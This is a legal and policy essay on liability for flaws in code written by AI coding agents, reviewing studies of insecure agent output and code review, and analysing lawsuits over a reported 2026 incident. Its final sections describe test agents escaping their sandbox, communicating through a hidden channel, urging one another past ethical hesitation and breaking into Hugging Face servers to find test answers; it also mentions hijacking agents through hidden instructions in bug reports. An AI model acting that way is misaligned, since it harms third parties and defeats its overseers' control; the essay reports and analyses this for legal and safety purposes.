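A safe harbour based on process relies on records to show what people did. When engineers wrote an assessment of how attackers might get into a system, at least one of them had to spend a few hours thinking about it. A coding agent can now produce the assessment, the test plan and the review notes in a few minutes, along with the code, so these records may not show that any person considered the risks.

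Coding agents can make complete records much less useful to a court as evidence of care. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of companies develop software carefully, and that before agents, 90% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones could produce complete records. Of every 100 companies, 62 had complete records and 54 of those were careful, so a court that saw such records could be about 87% confident that the company was careful. If agents let every company produce complete records, that figure falls to 60%, the same as if the court had not seen the records.

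Much of the existing guidance is vulnerable to this problem. NIST's secure-development framework lets developers identify their own risks and document how they addressed them. Even before agents could do this work, Dempsey complained that a developer could "lowball" the risk and so justify weak precautions. CISA's advice on secure design tells companies to "convene routine meetings with company executive leadership", and an agent can draft the minutes of those meetings. Dempsey called the likely result of such guidance a "checklist mentality".

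A process safe harbour can still be useful. Fuzz testing finds flaws whoever sets it up, and an expert can rerun the test to check the records. An agent might also examine every change for security problems when a human team would have examined one in ten. But a statute can no longer treat the existence of a document as proof that thought went into it. It could instead require evidence that someone else can reproduce, and checks that are independent of the agent that wrote the code. A second copy of the same model would be a poor reviewer if it tended to miss the same flaws.

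A legislature could go further and have auditors test the process by its results. An auditor might plant 50 missing authorisation checks in a copy of the company's software and count how many the company's normal process found before release. A company that found 45 would deserve some protection even if agents had done all the checking. This would cost more than reading a file, and companies would learn to look for the kinds of flaw that auditors plant, but an agent could not pass the test by writing a good report. Judging the process would matter less under Dempsey's floor, because no process, real or invented, would excuse a flaw on the list.

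### Bugs, vulnerabilities and rushed patches

Musser's objection to liability for vulnerabilities alone applies to nearly all of these schemes. Under the Solarium draft, a hospital might recover its losses if an attacker shut down its computers, but not if an ordinary bug did. This gap is wide for coding agents. No attacker was involved when an agent deleted PocketOS's database, so a law about exploited vulnerabilities would not have helped the car rental firms that lost their bookings.

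It is also unclear what counts as a vulnerability. Researchers have fooled a self-driving car's vision system into reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign by sticking tape on it. Musser doubts that the tape is an exploit, because exploiting a vulnerability normally means getting around a formal security barrier, which the tape does not do. Hidden instructions in a bug report raise the same question, since the agent had permission to read the report and simply followed the instructions in it. A statute that did not mention such attacks could leave courts arguing for years about whether one of the main ways of hijacking an agent involves a vulnerability.

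Musser's fear of rushed patches is most serious where the law sets a deadline. Even without a deadline, Intel fixed a vulnerability in some of its processors with a patch that slowed them by up to half. Customers who thought the patch worse than the vulnerability sued and lost because of the economic loss rule. Suppose a vendor under the Solarium draft reaches the ninetieth day with a fix it has barely tested. If it releases the fix now, there is a 5% chance of an outage that costs its customers $20 million, an expected loss of $1 million. Two more weeks of testing would remove that risk but leave the vulnerability open in the meantime, with a 1% chance of a $10 million theft, an expected loss of $100,000. The customers would much rather wait, but the vendor would be liable for the theft and not for the outage, so it releases the fix.

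Musser suspects that this bias reflects who has been asking for liability. The Solarium Commission and the White House cyber office are concerned with national security, so they may accept some broken computers in exchange for a hurried patch that keeps foreign spies out, though the computers' owners may disagree.

He also thinks that a fixed list of practices works poorly for crime. American courts have sometimes required landlords to protect their tenants from attackers. In the best-known case, from 1970, a landlord had stopped employing a doorman although he knew about a series of assaults in the building. Courts decide these cases by asking which crimes the landlord could foresee. A fixed list cannot adjust to foreseeable risk, so it may require too much of a company that nobody wants to attack and too little of one that holds state secrets.

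Supporters of a statute can reasonably answer that the bias towards rushed patches comes from a badly drawn duty, which Congress could correct by making vendors liable for careless patches or by extending the deadline when testing shows that a fix is unsafe. A legislature also does not have to copy the logic of landlord cases. Musser concedes that when confidential data is exposed, as in the file-upload example, the cause is usually a vulnerability rather than an ordinary bug. He also accepts that cyberattacks may be unusually hard to predict and may strike many customers at once, which could justify limiting liability for them.

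Covering every harmful bug poses a harder problem because it would greatly increase what vendors might owe. To limit this, Musser proposes a form of malpractice liability that restricts who can sue. A legislature that wanted to let strangers sue would need a workable cap on liability, and the Solarium draft shows how difficult it is to write one.

### Choi's objection to NIST's guidance

Choi doubts that a federal agency can write the standard, and he bases his argument on an earlier attempt. In 1965 Congress told the agency now called NIST to develop uniform computing standards for the federal government. Over the next ten years, the agency spent nearly four-fifths of its direct funding for this work on the task and published 27 standards, most of them on simple matters such as magnetic tape, punch cards and codes for states and counties. It issued 97 more in the following decade, including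 some on encryption and programming languages, but its influence then faded, and it has since withdrawn nearly all of them.

When the White House turned to NIST again in 2013, the agency produced voluntary risk-management frameworks instead of technical standards. These frameworks allow a wide range of practices and require no measurable results. Choi calls the retreat "the strongest possible indictment" of uniform federal mandates, since NIST knows more about setting standards than anyone else in government. A law like Ohio's therefore appears to adopt a federal standard but in practice lets each business choose its own. He concludes that software may have no single reasonable standard of care, and that legislators should allow many accepted ways of working.

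Dempsey agrees with much of this. One instruction in NIST's framework is to follow all secure coding practices "that are appropriate", and the developer decides which are. He thinks parts of the framework could become a safe harbour if CISA or the software industry made them more precise, but he would never use it as the floor. Choi's history is also less damaging to a floor than to a general standard, because NIST was trying to standardise how people build software, while a floor only forbids certain results. NIST's failure was also partly due to a shortage of funds and staff that government auditors described in a dozen reports.

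Choi could reply that a list of well-known mistakes leaves out most of what makes software dangerous. Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024) note that bugs can arise from unexpected interactions between programs, which no list will anticipate. Schneier responds that courts already handle complicated accidents. A car crash may involve several drivers, the design of the road and the weather, and restaurants can be liable for food poisoning even though they cannot eliminate every risk of it. This is a good argument for liability but a weaker one for a statute, because it leaves the difficult flaws to juries, whose verdicts Dempsey finds unhelpful.

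A statute can therefore give engineers certainty mainly about the mistakes they already know to avoid. But the missing authorisation check is one of those mistakes, and a rule against it should last. A rule that one customer must not be able to open another's files would have made sense twenty years ago, when Tower Records let customers do this. NIST's early standards took three to five years each to write, so a rule about how programmers should supervise coding agents could be out of date before it took effect.

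## How often agents write insecure code and how much review prevents

The Hand calculations in earlier sections used invented figures for how often an agent leaves a flaw and how often a careful reader catches it. Researchers have now measured the first rate many times but have hardly measured the second. Their figures for insecure code range from about 3% to well over half, largely because researchers count different things. Some set tasks and count the answers that fail a security test. Others scan existing code for suspicious patterns, which an attacker may not be able to exploit. A few count only published vulnerabilities that they can trace to an AI tool.

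### The 45% failure rate

The best-known figure comes from Veracode, a company that sells security scanners. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reported that Veracode gave 80 coding tasks to more than 100 language models and found a vulnerability in 45% of the results. According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), the model completes one function in each task, working from a comment that describes what the function should do but does not mention security. Veracode's own scanner then checks the code for one of four weaknesses.

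| Weakness | What an attacker can do | Share of results that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption | Read data that the program meant to protect | 14% |
| SQL injection | Make a database run the attacker's commands | 18% |
| Cross-site scripting | Plant code in a web page that other people open | 85% |
| Log injection | Forge entries in the program's records | 87% |

Veracode sets the same number of tasks for each weakness, so the overall rate depends heavily on which four weaknesses it chose. The failure rate would have been about 16% if it had tested only encryption and SQL injection, and about 86% if it had tested only the other two. None of the four is a missing authorisation check, so the 45% figure is weak evidence about the file-upload example.

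The rate has barely changed. In July 2026, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) put the average at 44%, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, still failed 32% of the time. Veracode tests bare models, not agents that can search a project, run the code and revise it. Its tasks also all offer a choice between a secure and an insecure method, while many ordinary changes involve no such choice. The figure is good evidence that flaws are common when nobody mentions security, but it does not mean that 45% of an agent's changes are insecure.

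### Agents working on whole projects

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested agents under more realistic conditions. They collected 150 vulnerabilities from real software and removed the code around each one, which could be a function, whole files or a large part of the project. An agent then had to rewrite the missing code from a description that did not mention security. Some hidden tests checked whether the software worked, and others attacked it while it was running. A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a scanner's warning because it shows somebody could exploit the flaw.

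The six agents produced working software in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but software that also resisted the attacks in only 16.4% to 25.1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest secure rate, ahead of the next agent's 24.7%, even though it lost some attempts because Anthropic's safety filter rejected them.

The agents handled some weaknesses much better than others. Across all six agents, 34% of attempts succeeded when the danger was a memory error, 18% when it was poor access control, and under 1% when it was an information leak. Wu and colleagues suggest that a good agent prevents memory errors as part of writing code well, whereas rules about who may see what depend on how people will use the software. The programmer in the file-upload example left out such a rule when he did not tell the agent that customers may open only their own files.

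In one test run, much like the file-upload example, the Kimi-K3 model rebuilt a file-import feature, wrote 33 checks of its own, and passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the feature worked. It failed all four security tests because its code carried out instructions that an attacker could embed in an uploaded file.

A claimant could not use these results as the probability P in the Hand formula. Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases and built every task around a mistake the original developers had made, so those developers had, in effect, failed every task. The benchmark can compare agents and identify the flaws they tend to miss, but it cannot show that agents are worse than people or how often an ordinary change is insecure.

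The risk also depends on the deployer's existing code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents the same task twice and varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. They used 20 such pairs from real C and C++ projects. On average, the share of solutions that withstood a known attack was 35 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. When agents instead wrote a new web application next to unrelated insecure ones, the share of results that both worked and were secure fell by only 3.4 points.

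A company that knows its old code has many vulnerabilities therefore has reason to expect more of them from its agent, and claimants could use the company's security records to prove this. A company with secure code could argue that published rates overstate its risk.

### Flaws in public code

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, examined code that people had published. In February 2024 they searched GitHub, the largest public host of software projects, for files with comments crediting an AI tool, then scanned the 7,703 files they collected with CodeQL, an open-source scanner. Of the 7,117 files they could analyse, 861 (12.1%) contained at least one recognised weakness. For ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, the two most common tools, the rate was 16% to 19% for Python and 3% to 7% for TypeScript.

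These files predate the common use of coding agents, and more than 90% were credited to ChatGPT. People who credit an AI tool in a comment may also be less experienced than most professionals. CodeQL cannot find logical flaws, so it would probably not flag the upload feature. The rate for agents today could be higher or lower than 12.1%.

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) collected 37,623 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) from five commercial agents and from human programmers between December 2024 and July 2025. Kraishan searched the added code in 8,933 of them for patterns that often indicate a weakness, such as a password written into the program. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the humans'. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Code was 9.5%, but its typical pull request was more than nine times as long as a human's.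 The differences between agents and people were negligible when Kraishan counted patterns per line.

Most changes probably do not affect security. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.53% of agents' "silent" pull requests, which attract no discussion, did not change the number of vulnerabilities in the project. This is consistent with the high failure rates in the benchmarks, because the benchmarks test only code where security matters. It also supports the policy of reading sensitive changes and leaving routine ones to automated checks.

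### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

The strongest evidence that agents cause real flaws comes from Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, which searches public security advisories for vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced. Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, it scanned 46,831 advisories and identified 78 such vulnerabilities, 43 of them critical or high in severity. Several resemble the file-upload example. In one, an outsider could register as an administrator of a video application without logging in. In another, a program identified trusted users by display name, which anyone could change.

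According to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, researchers linked 6 vulnerabilities disclosed in January 2026 to AI-generated code, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Wider use of agents could explain this rise even if their code was no worse than before.

AI's share of vulnerabilities is probably higher than the 78 in 46,831, or fewer than two in a thousand, that the team identified. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, said in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the team can count only cases with clear traces of AI. He gave the example of OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and appears to be heavily vibe-coded. Most traces of AI have disappeared from it, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases. Zhao estimated that the true total was five to ten times what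 the team detects. Even a complete count would not give an error rate, because nobody knows how much of the code in use was written by agents.

### Comparisons with human programmers

A claim that it was careless to use an agent at all depends on how often human programmers make the same mistakes, because the alternative was normally a human programmer. Suppose agents leave an access flaw in 2% of sensitive changes and programmers leave one in 3%. A company that replaced programmers with agents would make its customers safer if it wrote the same amount of code, but it would release more than three times as many flaws if the agents made five times as many changes. The comparison does not matter if the claimant complains only that nobody ran the $20 test.

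Of the main studies, only Kraishan's has a human baseline.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode | Functions that failed a scan | 44% | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Tasks in which the software worked and resisted attack | 25.1% for the best agent | None |
| Schreiber and Tippe | Files with a flagged weakness | 12.1% | None |
| Kraishan | Pull requests with a suspicious pattern | 2.9% | 4.6% |
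| Georgia Tech SSLab | Published vulnerabilities traced to AI | 78 | None |

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) likewise notes that security benchmarks typically lack matched human code. The existing comparisons conflict. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found more high-severity vulnerabilities in the AI code, whereas Kraishan found slightly fewer suspicious patterns in the agents' work. But people may give agents the easier tasks, which weakens Kraishan's comparison, and none of the eight types of pattern he looked for would reveal a missing authorisation check.

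*How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) explains why it is difficult to compare the security of human and model code fairly. Researchers have given models a description extracted from finished human code, which is a different task from the one the human faced. In another comparison, models and people had the same 72 tasks, but a single person wrote all the human code. Egli and Balebako propose giving both sides identical instructions and running their code in identical conditions. They have tested this only in a small feasibility study, so neither a claimant nor a deployer can yet prove whether agents write less secure code than the programmers they replace.

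### Security instructions

The easiest precaution is to ask the agent for secure code. Wu and colleagues repeated their tasks with four agents, adding one sentence that asked for an implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's results that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models improved by about 16 percentage points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by only one. The agents produced working software about as often as they had without the added sentence.

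A company has almost no excuse for omitting such a sentence, since it is so easy to add. But a customer would find it hard to prove that the sentence would have prevented a particular theft. With the sentence, the share of tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol produced working but insecure software fell from about 64% to 41%, a reduction of just over a third, so most of those flaws would probably have remained.

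More specific instructions may do better. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) cites an experiment by Kharma and colleagues in which detailed guidance on the weakness each task was likely to produce cut vulnerabilities by 94.5%. To write such guidance, someone must know which weakness to expect. In the file-upload example, the programmer could have included the missing rule that only a file's owner may open it.

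Other instructions can make agents' code less secure. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the project's existing style, the agents copied more of its flaws, and for one model the damage from insecure neighbouring applications doubled. A warning not to copy bugs helped in the C and C++ projects, but in the web applications it also made agents less likely to copy secure code. Many companies have good reasons to want consistent code, but a company that tells an agent to follow the style of existing code without checking that code first increases its own risk.

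### Automated scanning

Scanners are cheap and work well on flaws with a recognisable form, yet people often leave such flaws in place. An open-source tool found all 861 flawed files in Schreiber and Tippe's study after they had been published. If an attacker exploits a hard-coded password or a simple SQL injection, a company that never ran a scanner will struggle to justify that. After *The T.J. Hooper*, showing that its competitors did not scan either would not be enough.

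A scan may not detect a missing authorisation check. Kemper warns that automated tests can miss complex or novel vulnerabilities and also produce many false alarms. A clean report on the upload feature would therefore not excuse the company for skipping the $20 test.

Scanning also helps only if somebody acts on the results. Surikov had four Claude models write short Python programs from 26 prompts, then gave them the scanners' findings and a review by an AI model, and asked them to repair the code. The average number of findings fell by 57%, compared with 42% when the models received only the review. However, 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced at least one new kind of finding, so a careful company would scan again after each repair. Surikov measured success with the same scanners that supplied the findings, so the experiment does not show whether the repairs removed flaws that the scanners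 missed.

### Human review and misplaced trust

Kemper wrote in September 2025 that the only path to secure software "runs through manual review." There is little evidence that such review works. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites Fagan's 1976 report that formal inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing. Those inspections covered errors of every kind and involved assigned roles, preparation and a meeting. A modern reviewer often reads a change alone, and the change may come from an agent that produces hundreds a day. Egli and Balebako mention research that found manual security analysis highly variable.

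Kamalı and colleagues cite evidence that human reviewers who use AI assistance notice more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones. This may be because the assistant draws their attention to whatever is easiest to find.

There is also evidence that people trust generated code too readily. Schreiber and Tippe describe an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which participants with an AI assistant introduced more vulnerabilities than a control group but were more confident in their work. Surikov cites research that found developers skip critical review of AI-generated code and rate it as more secure than human code. But Egli and Balebako summarise a randomised trial by Sandoval and colleagues in which novices with an assistant wrote slightly better code that was no less secure. Both experiments used early assistants that suggested code to a person still writing the program. Someone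 who delegates a whole feature has less reason to look at the code, so over-trust could well be worse with agents, but neither experiment measured this.

Misplaced trust in the agent would not excuse the programmer who approved the upload feature, and it could make the company's position worse. If an employer can foresee that its reviewers will defer to an agent, it should not rely on their approval as its only safeguard.

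### Review by an AI model

Kemper also wrote that prompting an AI system could not find vulnerabilities, a view that was soon outdated. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported thousands of flaws found with AI. Agents can often find their own mistakes too. Sun and colleagues asked agents that had just written a vulnerability whether the code contained any bugs, and the three models tested identified the vulnerability in 64% to 76% of cases. When not asked, five models warned of it in only 0% to 12% of cases.

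It is therefore hard to defend leaving out the step of asking the agent to review its code. Suppose that review costs $5 and catches 70% of flaws. On the earlier figures for a sensitive change, it would avoid $5,600 of expected loss. However, the 70% comes from memory errors in C and C++, and agents may be worse at noticing a missing access rule. Sun and colleagues also questioned the agents only about vulnerable code, so nobody knows how many false alarms the same question would produce on sound code.

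Wu and colleagues conclude that having a second model review the first one's code would help. In their tests, at least one of the six agents succeeded in 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best agent alone. Their conclusion is plausible, but they measured how well the models write code, not how well they review it. A company with six versions of a feature would still have to work out which was secure.

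The models also tend to fail at the same tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about 25% of all tasks, but in only about 15% of those that Claude Fable 5 failed. In 56% of the tasks, no agent succeeded. A deployer that uses a second model as a reviewer should therefore not assume that the two models make independent mistakes.

### Using the evidence in court

The published rates make it very hard for a deployer to argue that it could not have foreseen insecure code. The kinds of flaw are also predictable. Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 675 security-related changes by agents and found that a few weaknesses kept recurring, including injection flaws and path traversal. A study from October 2026 would not show what a company should have known when it released software in late 2025, but Veracode's 45% figure was already in the press by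 late 2025.

Foreseeability does not establish P, because none of these studies estimates how often a particular company's changes are insecure. The company's own records would be better evidence. If it had found access flaws in 6 of its agent's last 300 sensitive changes, an expert could start from 2% instead of extrapolating from a benchmark.

The hardest question is what a court should require of human reviewers. On the earlier figures, an unread sensitive change carries an expected loss of $8,000. Reading it costs $200 and avoids $8,000 × c, where c is the share of flaws a reader catches, so reading is worthwhile if c is more than 2.5%. But customers must also prove that a reader would probably have caught the flaw the thief used. If the catch rate is their only evidence, c must be more than 50%.

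| Share of flaws a reader catches | Expected loss avoided by reading | Careless to skip it? | Can customers prove causation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $80 | No | No |
| 20% | $1,600 | Yes | No |
| 70% | $5,600 | Yes | Yes |

If review catches 20% of flaws, a company that skips it is careless, but four out of five thefts would have happened anyway. If courts responded by presuming that the missing review caused each theft, the company would pay for all five. It might then hire people to approve changes mainly to protect itself from lawsuits, while most of the flaws still reached its customers. Customers can avoid this problem if they have evidence about the particular flaw, for example that nine out of ten programmers notice it when they read the file.

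A court would therefore benefit most from knowing what share of security flaws ordinary programmers catch when they review agents' changes. To measure this, researchers could mix changes that lack authorisation checks in with genuine ones and have working programmers review them all at a normal pace, without telling them that the exercise is about security. Some reviewers should see human-written code instead, to show whether people read an agent's work less carefully. The researchers should also run scanners and an AI reviewer first, because a company that already uses both needs to know only what a human reviewer would catch that they miss.

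## When an agent's attack is more than its operator's carelessness

Negligence law often deals with what look like mistakes, such as a missing authorisation check. When an agent breaks into another company's computers, its operator may have been worse than careless, because the same act would be a crime if a person did it on purpose. The main example is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI was both the developer of the models and the operator of the agents.

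### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) explains that the company was measuring how well its models could exploit vulnerabilities. Each agent had to attack practice software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, since they would have spoiled the measurement. It had not allowed the agents to use the internet, communicate with agents working on other tasks, or access anyone else's systems. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models "were told to hack", but not to break into another company's servers.

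The agents exploited flaws in the test environment and reached the internet. They looked there for answers to the test, which they reasoned Hugging Face might be storing.

The attack lasted about two and a half days, and Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

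Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it without OpenAI's help and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI says that it began investigating after an alert from its own monitoring on 19 July, and that it linked its agents to the intrusion the next day. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the problem from Hugging Face. By either account, OpenAI made the link only after the attack had ended.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier, however.

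| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet | The testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents moving through the network | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team opened an incident | The team removed exposed credentials, blocked a known route and rebuilt the affected service |
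| About 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed | Agents regained internet access by 8 July |
| 10–12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None until 19 July |

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

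Other incidents are less useful as evidence of what OpenAI knew in July. Its agents attacked the software repository RubyGems in May and entered an Australian government health portal in June, but both cases became public later. California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but a claimant would need to know how many of those incidents happened before the attack on Hugging Face and how many anyone had noticed by then.

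### The two suits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint in detail. LASST sues under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices and lets a claimant rely on the breach of another statute. Here that statute is California's computer-crime law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes such access. LASST also cites AB 316, which bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously.

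*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and that about 700 of them joined the attack. LASST also blames OpenAI for removing the agents' cyber safeguards and, according to Lotz, for giving them tasks they could not solve as intended. OpenAI's figures lend some support to the claim about the tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

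To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, LASST must have lost money or property itself. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and others about the intrusion, which may be enough, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna on a similar basis. LASST is seeking an injunction rather than damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation. That wording might achieve little, because if agents escaped again and nobody at OpenAI realised, the company could argue that it had not knowingly done anything.

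Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued in the same court on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to enjoy. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it misled the public about its precautions. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

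Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing to carry out the continuous monitoring that its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). He wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation by each defendant. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by withholding details of other incidents (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

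OpenAI calls the intrusion a serious incident and LASST's suit "completely without merit". In response to California's suit, however, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that Bonta appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said the company would continue to work with Bonta's office.

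Neither suit had produced a reported ruling by early December. OpenAI's report confirms the main events, which the company had little reason to exaggerate. What its staff knew and how much they understood is still in dispute.

### Why neither suit may settle the standard of care

Neither suit appears to claim negligence. The title page of the state's complaint cites only unfair competition and nuisance, and LASST sued under the Unfair Competition Law. Four other non-profits sued OpenAI and four competitors under the same law on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, among the non-profits' lawyers.

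Hugging Face is the obvious claimant in negligence, but it has not sued. As the owner of the computers, it would also be able to claim compensation directly under the computer-crime statute. Whitmer said LASST acted because Hugging Face was not doing so, for reasons he called structural.

A court could therefore decide both cases without saying how carefully a developer must test an agent. On LASST's main claim, the court would ask whether OpenAI knowingly caused unauthorised access. OpenAI could win that claim if it did not, even if its precautions were poor, and could lose if it did, even if a reasonable company would have run the same test.

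The remaining claims, unfair practices and nuisance, come closer to the standard of care. California courts often decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm against its usefulness, and a nuisance must be unreasonable. A judge would therefore probably have to consider what stronger isolation or monitoring would have cost. The defendant's knowledge also matters in nuisance. When California counties and cities sued paint manufacturers over lead in old houses, the courts held the companies liable because they had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing of the hazard.

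A ruling on these claims could still be more informative than a negligence verdict. Judges decide unfair-competition claims without a jury and can explain their reasons, which would partly answer Dempsey's complaint about unexplained verdicts. But a trial court's decision does not bind other California courts, and it would become a precedent only if an appeal court endorsed its reasoning.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI concerns ChatGPT and was filed on 1 June, so it could not have covered an intrusion that happened the following month. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that two of the complaint's ten counts are for negligence and that the complaint accuses the chief executive, Sam Altman, of "reckless and willful conduct". A ruling might address an AI developer's duty to the public, but would probably give little guidance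 on how to isolate an agent.

### What OpenAI's people knew

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies, told KQED that the same intrusion would likely be a federal crime if a foreign state had carried it out intentionally. Security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's position is less clear because the offence is to "knowingly hack a website", and OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face.

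The most conventional way to decide what a company knew is to ask what its people knew. OpenAI knew its agents would break into practice systems, because it had told them to, but it controlled those systems, so the agents had permission. LASST must show that someone at OpenAI knew the agents were entering systems without permission, or were about to. The sightings in late May show that staff knew agents were breaking the rules of the test by using the internet, but not that anyone knew of a break-in. No public evidence shows that anyone connected the agents with Hugging Face before 20 July.

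LASST alleges in the alternative that OpenAI's staff were wilfully blind. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A California court would not have to use that definition for a state statute, but LASST may have to prove as much. The on-call staff examined the alert on 27 June and decided to let the test continue. If they misjudged what they saw, they were not avoiding the truth. An internal message telling staff to stop asking where the agents were going would be much stronger evidence of wilful blindness.

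OpenAI also argues that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the agents had set up a way to communicate, or understand its significance, although another team had observed both that activity and the internet access in May. This is a poor excuse because OpenAI designed its own reporting lines. California's Civil Code treats a principal as having notice of what its agent (here a person, such as an employee) knows and ought, with ordinary care, to pass on. A court could therefore find that OpenAI had notice of the escapes in May.

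Knowledge of wrongdoing is harder to establish than notice. Suppose one engineer knows that agents have reached the internet, a second knows they have found somebody's passwords, and a third knows they have started sending commands to an unfamiliar server. None of the engineers knows that a break-in is happening, although their combined information would show it. Courts have disagreed about whether to combine such fragments, and they are more willing to do so to establish what a company knew than what it intended.

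It also would not be enough to argue that a company running thousands of risky tests is practically certain to injure somebody. The Restatement's commentary limits intent based on practical certainty to cases of harm to a particular person or a small group in a limited area. Before July, Hugging Face was one of a vast number of organisations that an escaped agent could have attacked.

### What the agents appeared to intend

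The evidence looks very different if the agents' own messages count. OpenAI has published parts of the text the agents generated about what to do next as they worked. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused until a third agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. LASST quotes an independent investigation by the research group METR, which found that some agents described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical".

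If an employee had written these messages, a jury could easily infer that he knew he lacked permission. It would not matter that the agents were trying to get a better test score and not to harm Hugging Face. As with the welder's prank, the wrong is the unwanted contact, which the agents pursued deliberately.

The messages are also better evidence than an explanation written after the event, such as the "confession" that PocketOS's owner obtained from his agent, because they preceded the acts and partly predicted them. But a model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its choice. The agents also disagreed with one another, so a court would have to decide which of the 700 to believe. A few quotations selected by OpenAI or METR cannot show what most of the agents were doing.

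The larger problem is that the messages give no basis for attributing the agents' apparent knowledge to OpenAI. AB 316 does not solve this, because LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The law also applies only when the AI allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and LASST's only harm was the cost of its staff's time.

Ayres and Balkin's presumption about an AI system's intentions would let a court treat the intrusion as deliberate without studying the messages, but the court would need another rule to attribute that presumed intention to the company. Employment law is an imperfect model for such a rule. An employer may have to compensate the victim of an employee's deliberate wrong, as it would for a careless one, but this does not mean that the employer intended the wrong.

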